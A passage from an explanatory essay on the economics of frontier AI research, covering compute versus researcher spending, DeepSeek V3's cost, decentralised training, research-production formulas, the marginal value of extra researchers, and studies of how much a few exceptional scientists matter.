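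The leading labs now spend more on research computing than on researchers. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else apart from serving customers. The gap is proportionally larger at two Chinese companies with more exact figures. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half. This fits the view that compute matters most, but it also reflects how expensive chips are. A lab with chips but nobody able to design good experiments would get very little for its money.

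### Whether money is enough

High spending can keep a leader ahead because better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

However, a company can start the loop without having the most compute. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had about a third less compute than OpenAI, by Epoch AI's median estimates, but by the following summer it reportedly had more revenue. Part of that difference comes from accounting, as You and Bye explain. When customers buy Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of such sales. Still, Anthropic grew much faster than OpenAI because many customers wanted its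 models.

SpaceXAI, by contrast, built some of the world's largest data centres quickly but now rents some of the capacity to competitors. Its contract with Anthropic is worth up to $120.5 billion. If having the chips were enough to lead, renting them to a rival would make little sense. But Anthropic's willingness to pay that much shows how badly a lab with good models needs more compute.

Even a rich lab can't immediately buy all the compute it wants. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi thought the most striking new fact in the filing was that Anthropic still had most of the money it had raised. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Yet the company told investors that it had less compute than customers wanted, and that it bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A lab's position in late 2026 therefore depends partly on what it ordered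 in 2025, when it had to guess how good its models would be.

Orders this large are also risky. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, and it can cancel many of these contracts only if the supplier fails to deliver. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute, although the largest labs are planning projects that cost far more than their profits. If models stopped improving as compute grew, a lab with big contracts would be in more trouble than one with small ones.

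### Why experiments cost more than the final run

Final runs get a small share, Denain and Wu explain, because there are many plausible ways to improve a frontier model and a lab doesn't know in advance which will work at scale. It therefore has to test many of them, as well as generate training data.

Small tests can together use more compute than the final run. Suppose a lab tests 200 ideas, each with 1% of the final run's compute, and then tests the ten best with 10% each. The first round uses as much compute as two final runs, and the second as much as one. If the tests use the chips half as efficiently as the final run does, they take as much chip time as six final runs. The final run is then one-seventh of the total, or about 14%, which lies between Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI and MiniMax.

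A lab with more compute can therefore train bigger models, test more ideas, and run those tests closer to full size, where the results are more reliable. Epoch AI calculates that a lab with a million H100-equivalents, fewer than OpenAI had at the end of 2025, could train dozens of GPT-4-scale models at the same time. But the value of these tests depends on the ideas being tested, which still have to come from people or AI systems.

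### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model for $5.576 million. It got this by multiplying 2.788 million hours on H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

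That is ten times as much as GPT-3, at a cost only a fifth higher than Li's estimate for GPT-3. DeepSeek had much better chips than OpenAI had in 2020, and used them very well.

The $5.6 million left out salaries and, as DeepSeek's report stated, earlier research and experiments, but many people took it to be the whole cost of competing with American labs. If the final run took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies Denain and Wu examined, DeepSeek's research compute cost between $25 million and $58 million in total. DeepSeek also needed 2,048 H800 chips to finish the run in about eight weeks. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would have cost more than $60 million.

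DeepSeek's own tests showed V3 performing about as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. He added that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost his company a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so the cost gap was much smaller than people thought. Amodei had reasons to play down V3, since he was a competitor arguing for limits on chip exports to China, but the release dates support his claim that it trailed American models by months. V3 showed that a skilled lab with a few thousand chips could follow the frontier closely, though OpenAI had already moved on to models that reason at length before answering.

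DeepSeek was also an unusual outsider. It belonged to a hedge fund that had bought thousands of chips before the United States restricted their sale, and it employed some of China's best young researchers. A university couldn't easily have done the same, even with a grant of $5.6 million.

### Falling costs for the same ability

V3 was part of a wider trend. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months, which means that it falls nearly threefold each year. If so, a lab with a tenth of the leader's budget could match the leader's current model in

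ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

without spending any more. Cheaper chips would shorten this. But some of the improvements work best at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, so a small lab may not get the full threefold gain.

By that time the leader would have moved on. Suppose instead that the smaller lab increases its compute as fast as the leader does, by a factor of four a year, and learns every new method immediately. Each lab's compute, adjusted for better methods, then grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12 a year. The smaller lab is always

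ln 10 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years

behind, or about 11 months. Better methods reduce the delay, but they never let the smaller lab catch up, because the leader can use them too. To overtake, it would need a method that the leader doesn't have, and would have to keep it secret.

In practice, nobody learns every method immediately. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that learning from the leaders probably can't make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Companies don't usually work out what the leader did on the day a new model is released, and even one that did might need three months to train its own version.

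A follower can save time through distillation, which means training on a leading model's answers. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Distillation may help explain why some followers are closer than the calculation suggests. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind the best closed models. But a company that depends on distillation needs somebody else to build the better model first.

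### Training over the internet

Another way to avoid the cost of a cluster is to connect many people's computers. Millions of people own graphics cards that are idle most of the time. Connecting them is difficult because the computers have to exchange enormous amounts of data during training.

In the simplest method, each participant has a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. After every batch, they combine their changes so that the copies stay the same. For a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, one set of changes stored at two bytes per parameter takes up about 1.3 terabytes. At 60 megabits a second, a typical upload speed according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, sending the changes once takes two days, and training involves many batches. Epoch AI estimates that training such a model this way over the internet would take 5,000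 years.

With newer methods, participants send much less data because they can train separately for many steps before combining their changes, and can send only the most important ones. The largest run of this kind in 2026, measured by compute, appears to be Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anybody with the right equipment could join without permission. The paper *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the model's results as competitive with those of models trained in ordinary data centres, including Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. It also acknowledges that the models differed in their data and training methods, so the comparison isn't fully controlled.

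The run was open to anyone, but the equipment it required seriously restricted who could join. About 20 participants each used eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* puts the cost of such a setup at roughly $50 an hour. Macrocosmos develops a competing system, so it has an interest in stressing the expense, but few people own eight B200s.

Macrocosmos's model, Orion-100B, has more parameters than Covenant-72B. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, from an outlet that covers the cryptocurrency network behind both projects, calls its training the largest decentralised run ever announced. But the run used only 48 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Even at their peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second each, these chips would need about a year to match the number of operations in Covenant-72B's training. Unless the run lasted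 that long, it was larger only in the number of parameters.

Pluralis-8B comes closer to using ordinary people's computers. The run lasted 40 days in 2026 and involved 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, whose owners could join or leave at any time. Each machine held only one stage of the model and passed its results to the next, so no participant needed enough memory for the whole model or had a full copy of it. *Agora* (2026), which describes the system, reports 63% of the efficiency of a comparable run on H100s in a data centre.

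The amounts of compute are still small by the standards of a frontier lab. In the table below, the GPT-4 figure is the outside estimate that Byrnes uses. Each of the others is six times the number of parameters used per token, multiplied by the number of tokens.

| Model | Year | How it was trained | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | One cluster | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1 |
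| GPT-4 | 2023 | Data centre | 2 × 10²⁵ | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | One cluster | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10 |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | Internet, about 20 participants | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1.5 |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | Internet, 330 machines | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.08 |

Covenant-72B came three years after GPT-4 and used about a fortieth of its compute. Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem "a bit old fashioned in 2026". Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he may be biased, but the amount of compute supports his judgement.

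At the speed of the Pluralis run, matching GPT-4's training would take about 85 years. With 33,000 similar machines, 100 times as many, it would take ten months if the system stayed as efficient, but nobody has shown that it would. The result would still be a model on the scale of those from 2023. Training over the internet lets outsiders build useful models without a data centre or a company's permission, but for now it leaves them years behind the frontier, much further behind than DeepSeek was.

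## Whether more researchers bring proportionally more progress

A lab may wait more than a year for chips it orders, but it can hire researchers within months. How much the new researchers speed up the work depends on whether they can do anything useful without more chips, how often they duplicate other people's work, and how many good ideas remain. Economists have a formula for research that accounts for these factors, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies it to AI labs.

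### A formula for research

Let A stand for the quality of a lab's algorithms, so that doubling A doubles what the lab can do with a given amount of compute. The formula is

Ȧ = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

Ȧ is how fast A rises, and θ is a constant that measures how productive research is in general. K is research compute, L is labour, and F combines the two into one quantity of research effort.

The exponent λ sets the parallelization penalty. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and a lab needs four times the effort to go twice as fast.

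Duplicated work alone can produce a penalty like this. Suppose there are 100 promising ideas, and each researcher picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. On average, 50 researchers will test about 40 different ideas and 100 researchers will test about 63. Doubling the staff therefore multiplies the number of ideas tested by 1.6, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.7. Doubling it again, to 200, raises the number to only 87, and λ falls to about 0.45. A single lab can avoid much of this waste by keeping a list of who is testing what, but rival labs keep their experiments secret from each other. The formula treats λ as constant, but as in this example, it probably falls as a field adds researchers.

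The other exponent, φ, describes how past discoveries affect later ones. If φ is 1, the same effort improves the algorithms by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find. With a φ of 0.5, for example, the same effort improves a lab's algorithms at half the previous percentage rate once they are four times better. If φ is above 1, each discovery makes the next one so much easier that progress accelerates even with a fixed number of people, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

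That leaves F, the research effort:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here γ is the weight of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use F = K^γ × L^(1−γ) instead. Doubling both inputs doubles F, whatever the value of σ.

The importance of σ is clear when only one input grows. Suppose both inputs have equal weight and a lab starts with K = L = 1, so its effort is also 1. It then increases its number of researchers tenfold but gets no more chips.

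| Elasticity (σ) | Effort after a tenfold increase in labour | Rate of progress if λ is 0.5 | Most effort possible with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 2.1 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.8 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is 0.5, an infinite number of researchers would be only twice as effective as the original staff, because the fixed supply of chips would limit their work. If the elasticity is zero, hiring more researchers without adding chips would not increase progress at all.

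More researchers can save compute by planning experiments more carefully, discarding bad ideas early and learning more from small tests. But someone still has to test the ideas that survive, and some of those tests need thousands of chips no matter how good the plan is.

### What the labs bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the labs' own choices. When chips get cheaper relative to staff, a cost-conscious lab will use more compute per employee, and the easier it is to replace people with chips, the more it will do so. In symbols,

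ln(K ÷ L) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + a constant,

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If a 1% rise in wages relative to compute goes with a 2% rise in compute per employee, σ is 2.

They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This gave them only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, and 11 were from DeepMind. They assumed that AI systems did none of the research labour in this period, and allowed for lasting differences between the labs. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes.

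They then tried a second version, in which labour combines with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run instead of with raw compute. This number depends on research compute divided by the compute for training the lab's current models, since a test of a given relative size takes more compute as models grow. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

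The two versions give different results because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute falls to a tenth but the newest models need 100 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. Over the study's period, labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. In the first version, they were spending more on an input that had become cheaper, as one would expect if compute could replace researchers. In the second, they were spending more on an input that had become more expensive, which makes sense only if researchers couldn't replace compute.

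Whitfill and Wu don't firmly choose between the two versions. The first has somewhat better data. But if it were correct, the estimate should not have changed when they accounted for the size of the labs' training runs, and it changed completely. The second assumes that labs have not become better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. If they have, it overstates how much researchers depend on compute.

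### How weak the data are

The study's least reliable figure is research compute, which the labs don't publish. The Information reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu assumed the same ratio for every lab in every year. But Denain and Wu's later estimate implies that OpenAI spent more than nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final training runs. The Information's "training" figure probably included many experiments.

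An error in the ratio of research compute to training compute would not affect the estimates if it were the same factor everywhere, because the method uses only changes over time. A ratio that changed between 2014 and 2024 could bias both estimates, especially the second. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every lab can run the same number of full-size experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that they have in effect assumed the number of experiments to be constant.

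The second estimate therefore comes from labs' hiring, not from changes in how many experiments they ran. Once the growth of their training runs is accounted for, labs did not employ fewer people as people became more expensive relative to chips. A fast-growing company might keep hiring for many reasons, such as having a new product to sell.

The staff numbers have a similar problem because they include everyone at the company. This is harmless only if researchers remain a constant share of staff, which is unlikely given the labs' recent hiring of salespeople. Financial statements provided good wage data only for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu relied on job advertisements, news reports and websites where employees post their salaries. They also assumed that salary was always 40% of total pay. If equity has become a larger part of total pay,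 pay has risen faster than the data show, and the first estimate of σ is too high. A falling share of researchers among the staff would make it too low.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar. That is fair for the second version, where the elasticity stayed close to zero or below it. The first version is less stable. Using only the years from 2020 onwards, σ falls to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. With a different way of calculating compute prices, σ falls to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute complements rather than substitutes. Ten times as many researchers would then increase effort by a factor of 2.9 instead of 4.6.

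Both researchers also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. Other values for σ mostly come from outside AI. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which people had used because they had nothing closer. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) takes 0.61 from an economic model of automation, with a range from 0 to 0.83. His elasticity describes how easily one research task can replace another, so it isn't quite the same quantity. At 0.7, a tenfold increase in labour would raise effort by a factor of 2.4.

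### Small increases are easier to judge

Estimating what a few more researchers would add doesn't require knowing σ. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard economic result that, if a lab divides its budget well, a 1% increase in one input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of the cost. If it didn't, the lab could have got more research for the same money by shifting spending between chips and staff.

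One estimate is that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. In 2025, staff costs made up between 25% and 41% of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, although Anthropic's figure includes costs other than pay. If the share is a third, adding 10% more researchers with the same compute raises research effort by about 3%. With a λ of 0.5, the rate of progress then rises by 1.6%.

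People account for a far larger share of research costs in most other sciences than in AI. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) reports that equipment and software made up about 6% of American academic research spending in science and engineering in 2020. From 151 computer-vision models, the paper estimates that research using deep learning would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research. For research in general, it assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 32% faster (an elasticity of 0.4), in line with earlier studies. The figure for AI should be lower if progress there really depends so much more on compute.

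This agrees with a guess by a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, quoted in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, that the programme might go about five times faster with ten times the compute. Under the formula, ten times the compute can raise effort by at most a factor of ten, so a fivefold speed-up requires a λ of at least 0.7. If σ is 1, it also means that ten times as many researchers with the same chips would at most double the speed. But the remark was casual ("or something like that"), and a researcher who often has to wait for chips may overestimate how much extra chips would help.

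Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, and compare the results. Since this would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Even with enough chips, hiring can fail to speed up progress if researchers become less productive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of effective researchers multiplied by their productivity. In the industries, products and companies they examined, the number of effective researchers had risen a lot while their productivity had fallen sharply.

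The study's best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. To keep up the same rate of doubling, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers by the time of the study as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by almost 7% a year over a little more than 40 years.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why a constant percentage should be the standard. Doubling a chip's components adds a thousand if it started with a thousand and a billion if it started with a billion, so in absolute terms researchers have become far more productive. For AI, though, percentages are a sensible measure. Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and in their figures each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points whether the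 model is small or large. If doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much, a lab has to keep doubling it to gain points at a steady rate.

The figures for AI fit the same pattern as those for computer chips, but with much faster growth. Cunningham and colleagues adopt Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year, and assume that research effort, counting both people and compute, grew at about the same rate. The ratio of these two growth rates, which they call the return to research, is therefore about 1. On these figures, labs tripled their effort each year to keep improving algorithms by the same percentage.

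The estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list annual rates of improvement from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold, when every stage of development is counted. With effort tripling each year, these rates would give returns of about 0.4 and 2.1. Tadepalli estimates 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and lists published central estimates from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. For his own estimate, he measures research growth by staff numbers alone, so some of the progress he attributes to researchers may have come from their growing supply of chips.

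In the formula, the return to research equals λ ÷ (1 − φ). A return of 1 could mean that there is no parallelization penalty (λ is 1) and φ is 0, or that λ and φ are both 0.5. Tadepalli points out that growth rates like these can't separate λ from φ. A rough estimate of what a growing research effort has achieved therefore doesn't show how much of that effort researchers wasted by getting in each other's way.

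The return does say something about a lab that doubles in size once and then grows at its old rate. Suppose that it doubles both its researchers and their compute, that the return is 1, and that it relies only on its own discoveries. At first it pulls ahead, but it also reaches the harder ideas sooner, so its growth rate gradually falls back to what it was. In the end its algorithms are twice as good as they would otherwise have been. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that is a lead of

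ln 2 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years,

or between seven and eight months. If the lab doubles only its researchers and they account for a third of the effort, the lead is about two and a half months. A rival might consider that worth paying for, but it is nothing like twice the progress.

### What one more person adds

The same formula gives a rough value for a single researcher. Suppose the rate of progress in a field is proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of people working in it. One more person multiplies it by

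((N + 1) ÷ N)^λ ≈ 1 + λ ÷ N,

so progress speeds up by a fraction λ ÷ N. No one has measured λ for AI research, and Whitfill and Wu list it among the things they hope to estimate. The calculation below assumes it is 0.5.

Adding one person to the 20,900 technical staff that Zeki counted at ten companies speeds up progress by 0.5 ÷ 20,900, or about 0.0024%. Over a year, that brings the field's work forward by 13 minutes. Adding one person to the roughly 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety speeds up progress in that field by 0.083%, or about seven hours a year.

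Both numbers assume that compute grows in proportion to the number of researchers. If compute stays fixed and labour accounts for a third of research effort, the 13 minutes fall to about four. Both numbers also assume that hiring the newcomer raises the total number of researchers by one. If the lab would otherwise have hired the next applicant, the newcomer adds only the difference between their own contribution and that applicant's.

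The effect in the safety field is about 35 times larger, and that ratio would be the same for any λ the two fields share. This is the arithmetic behind the advice to work on neglected problems. Someone who thinks 1% faster progress is equally valuable in either field should choose safety, and so should someone who thinks it is ten times as valuable at the frontier. A field that few people have worked in may also still have easy discoveries left, which strengthens the case for choosing it.

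But the ratio of 35 depends heavily on who is counted. If the frontier field includes only people who train frontier models, it may have about 6,000 people. If the safety count also missed half of the people who belong in it, the true number is 1,200, and the ratio falls to 5. Anyone can also make a field look neglected by defining it narrowly enough. In a speciality with ten people, one more adds 5%, but that number is little evidence of whether the speciality matters.

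The two fields may also have different values of λ. With a ratio of 35, the difference would hardly matter, since λ in safety would have to be below about 0.015 to cancel the advantage. With a ratio of 5, a λ of 0.1 would cancel it. The difference could also favour the smaller field. Whitfill and Wu's formula doesn't allow λ to exceed 1, but someone who joins a group of three may be the first person able to check the others' work, and so may add more than a proportional share.

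Access to compute may differ too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that abundant AI labour would speed up mathematics more than drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. The same should be true of human labour. A safety researcher who works on theory needs little besides time, but one who wants to study how a frontier model behaves during training needs a lab's permission and many of its chips, and may add nothing without them, as in the last row of the table.

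The calculation also treats people as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that such formulas imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. λ ÷ N is therefore a poor guide to any particular person's effect, though an average is still useful to people who have no idea how good they will be at research.

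Finally, the percentages measure different things. At the frontier, 1% faster progress means a given level of ability arrives slightly sooner. In safety, it might mean a somewhat better test for deception, or a proof that a popular method doesn't work, and no common unit exists for comparing these with a more capable model. Some safety researchers think frontier models are already improving too fast, so they would count the 13 minutes that a new recruit saves a lab each year as a harm.

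## How much depends on a few exceptional people

An average like λ ÷ N doesn't show whether a few researchers matter far more than the rest. People who believe they do are usually combining three claims: that output is very unequal, that the talent of the most productive people explains the difference, and that nobody could replace them.

Each claim can be true without the next. Suppose one researcher at a lab of ten people produces half of its improvements. That may be because she has half of the lab's chips, in which case a colleague with the same chips might have done as well. Even if her talent is the reason, a rival might have found the same improvements three months later, or the lab might have hired someone nearly as good.

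### Unequal output

The usual evidence for inequality is a pattern that the American statistician Alfred Lotka described in 1926. If A(n) is the number of authors in a field who write n papers, Lotka's law is

A(n) = A(1) ÷ nᵃ,

where a is often close to 2. Take 1,000 authors, let a be exactly 2, and suppose that nobody writes more than 100 papers. Then 612 of them write a single paper, 153 write two, 68 write three and 38 write four. Only 58 write ten or more, but those 58 produce about 45% of all the papers.

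Lotka's way of counting made some of this inequality hard to interpret. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016) explains that he counted names in the index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916 and credited each joint paper only to its senior author. A professor with a dozen assistants could therefore get credit for all their work, so having the most papers in Lotka's count didn't necessarily mean having done the most chemistry.

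In AI, output looks less concentrated. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) found that an exponent of 2.84 fitted the AI literature well, with about 81% of authors writing one paper. With the same limit of 100 papers, authors with ten or more would make up 0.7% of the total and write about 9% of the papers. This may be partly because a fast-growing field has many newcomers who haven't had time to write a second paper. The study also predates most of the recent boom, and paper counts are a crude measure because they give the Transformer paper the same weight as a paper nobody read.

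Publication counts are a nearly useless measure of individual contributions inside a closed lab. An engineer who finds the fault behind a failed training run may get no paper for it, and the same is true of a manager who cancels a bad project before it uses up a month of chip time. According to Nolan, Google DeepMind's stricter rules make it especially hard to publish commercially valuable techniques, so a researcher whose work becomes more useful could stop appearing in the literature. The labs' internal records would give a better picture, but outsiders can't see them, so contributions could be more or less unequal than the published papers suggest.

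### A few large innovations

Researchers can also measure the innovations themselves and then ask who made them. Gundlach and colleagues' tests on small models left most of the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency unexplained. To look for the rest, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared how quickly each improved with more compute.

They assumed that no model could get its loss below 1.9 on the text they used. Above that level, the loss L followed

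L − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and
L − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.093) for modern Transformers,

where C is again the training compute. Ten times as much compute removes about 14% of the avoidable loss in an LSTM and 19% in a Transformer. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. To reach one modest level of performance, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer, and to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much.

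Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to a typical large training budget for 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Efficiency gains multiply, so the table also lists them as doublings, which can be added.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers, sized by the rule of 2020 | 352× | 8.5 |
| From the 2020 rule to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data | 3.7× | 1.9 |
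| All other innovations they included | 2.6× | 1.4 |
| Together | About 3,360× | 11.7 |

The switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of the doublings, and "Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 paper by eight people, contributed most to it. Chinchilla accounts for another 16%. Most of the remaining changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 1.5 each. If these numbers are roughly right, very few ideas produced most of the progress.

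These estimates may be wrong. Gundlach and colleagues extended their trends to more than 10,000 times the compute of their largest models. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by up to 25%, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, although the Transformer and Chinchilla together still provided most of it. The estimates also exclude improvements in training data and everything after 2023, including the methods that train models to reason at length.

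Even if the estimate is right, it is hard to use it to assign credit to individuals. At the scale of the small experiments, switching to the Transformer cut the compute needed by roughly a factor of eight, and most of the 352-fold gain appears only in runs that use far more compute. A lab in 2023 would have needed hundreds of times as much compute without the eight authors' design, but the design would have been a useful but modest improvement if nobody had paid for the larger runs. Most of the gain depended on both groups, so crediting each with everything that depended on it would add up to more than 100%.

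Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress mostly favoured large scale. They describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until there is enough training compute to take advantage of it. In that case, a brilliant researcher at a lab with few chips would appear to achieve nothing, but would be recognised as brilliant if the lab bought more chips a few years later.

Scale can also look like progress when nobody has discovered anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a lab that trains the same Transformer design every year with more compute. Its algorithms seem to get 63% more efficient annually when compared with an LSTM, but don't improve at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. This is because the Transformer's existing advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. The apparent gain comes from the lab's chip budget and a 2017 paper, so its research director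 shouldn't get credit for it.

Smaller contributions overlap as well. Multiplying the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured for individual changes gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together produced only 7.9. Crediting every inventor with the full gain measured for their own change would therefore count far more progress than took place. The size of the gain from Chinchilla depends on how many labs had followed the 2020 rule, and for many models nobody outside the lab knows whether it did.

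The Transformer is still the best evidence in AI that a few people can make a large difference, but nobody can know whether those particular people were necessary. Several people often make the same discovery independently, so somebody else might have published a similar design by 2018 or 2019.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Economists have come closer to such a test in biology and medicine, because some leading scientists die suddenly, at more or less random times. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while active in research. They chose scientists for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. They compared the output of the dead scientists' co-authors with that of similar researchers whose eminent co-authors were still alive.

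After a star died, the co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. Each star had an average of 47 co-authors in the data. If they were about equally productive, the loss equaled the output of two to four of them, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

The losses were greater for co-authors who worked on topics close to the star's, and when the star's work was heavily cited. But co-authors did no worse when the star had good connections to the main public funder, the National Institutes of Health, so the loss of a powerful patron doesn't seem to explain the decline. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost an "irreplaceable source of ideas".

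*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), a larger study, found that a star's death affected the field quite differently from the people around the star. It covered 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, some suddenly and others after an illness. The researchers took each paper on which a star was last author (the usual position for the head of a laboratory) in the final five years of life, and used software to find other papers on the same narrow topic. This gave them 3,076 small subfields that had lost a star, which they compared with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were alive.

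After a star's death, papers in the subfield by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Because collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, the subfield's total output rose by 5.2%. That last estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no change, but a big decline is very unlikely.

The newcomers' papers were often important. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter didn't rise. The growth came mainly from papers that didn't cite earlier work in the subfield, and the newcomers were mostly people from other fields, not the star's local rivals. The researchers found little sign that stars had used money or editorial power to keep others out. They think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge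 a famous scientist on their own subject.

The two studies are compatible, because collaborators may be unable to replace a star even though the field continues at about the same speed in a somewhat different direction. The 20.7% fall covers only papers in the star's subfield, and some collaborators may have moved to other topics, so it doesn't mean that they lost a fifth of their total output.

There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to AI. Azoulay and his co-authors warn against using the 2019 results for fields with a different structure, such as "big science", where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do all the work. Frontier AI has become such a field. A biologist who wants to enter a dead rival's subfield needs a grant and a laboratory, while someone who wants to replace the head of a frontier training team needs a company's permission to use its cluster.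 New papers also took years to fill the gap, and a two-year delay matters more to a lab whose rivals are a few months behind than to an academic field.

Death also differs from resignation, the usual way labs lose people, because a scientist who resigns can join a competitor. The closest parallel in AI to the scientists who kept outsiders away may be a research leader whose favourite approach gets most of the chips. If that leader leaves, colleagues may be able to test other approaches, but this is speculation.

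### What employers pay

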